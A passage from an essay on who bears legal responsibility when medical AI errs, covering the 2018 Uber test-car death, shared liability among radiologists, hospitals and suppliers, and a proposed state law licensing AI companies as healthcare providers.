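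An accident outside medicine shows that the person and the company can both be at fault. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators criticised the driver's distraction and found that Uber had not done enough to ensure that drivers supervised the car, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

Critics rightly note that a signature doesn't prove control, which is a stronger argument for sharing responsibility than for removing the doctor's. Malpractice law requires doctors to be reasonably careful, not perfect. If careful radiologists catch 70% of an AI's errors, they miss the other 30% despite taking care. Seeded tests, in which errors are planted deliberately, could show a court how often competent colleagues miss a similar error and help it distinguish an understandable miss from carelessness.

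Responsibility could then depend on what each party could control. A supplier would answer for a fault or a limit it failed to disclose, and a hospital for giving radiologists too little time or ignoring signs of drift. A radiologist would answer for not making a check they had the time and information to make. A decision log would help establish which of these happened.

This division works less well once an AI treats patients without a reviewer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would license the AI company as a healthcare provider. The company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one if its AI did at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider. Earlier versions of the law failed in Idaho and Iowa.

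The proposal gives patients a company to hold responsible instead of a doctor who never saw the case. Its weakness is that a company would automatically receive a provisional licence, based on its own sworn statement, if the state didn't decide within 90 days. Utah required much more evidence before letting an AI prescribe acne cream without prior approval.
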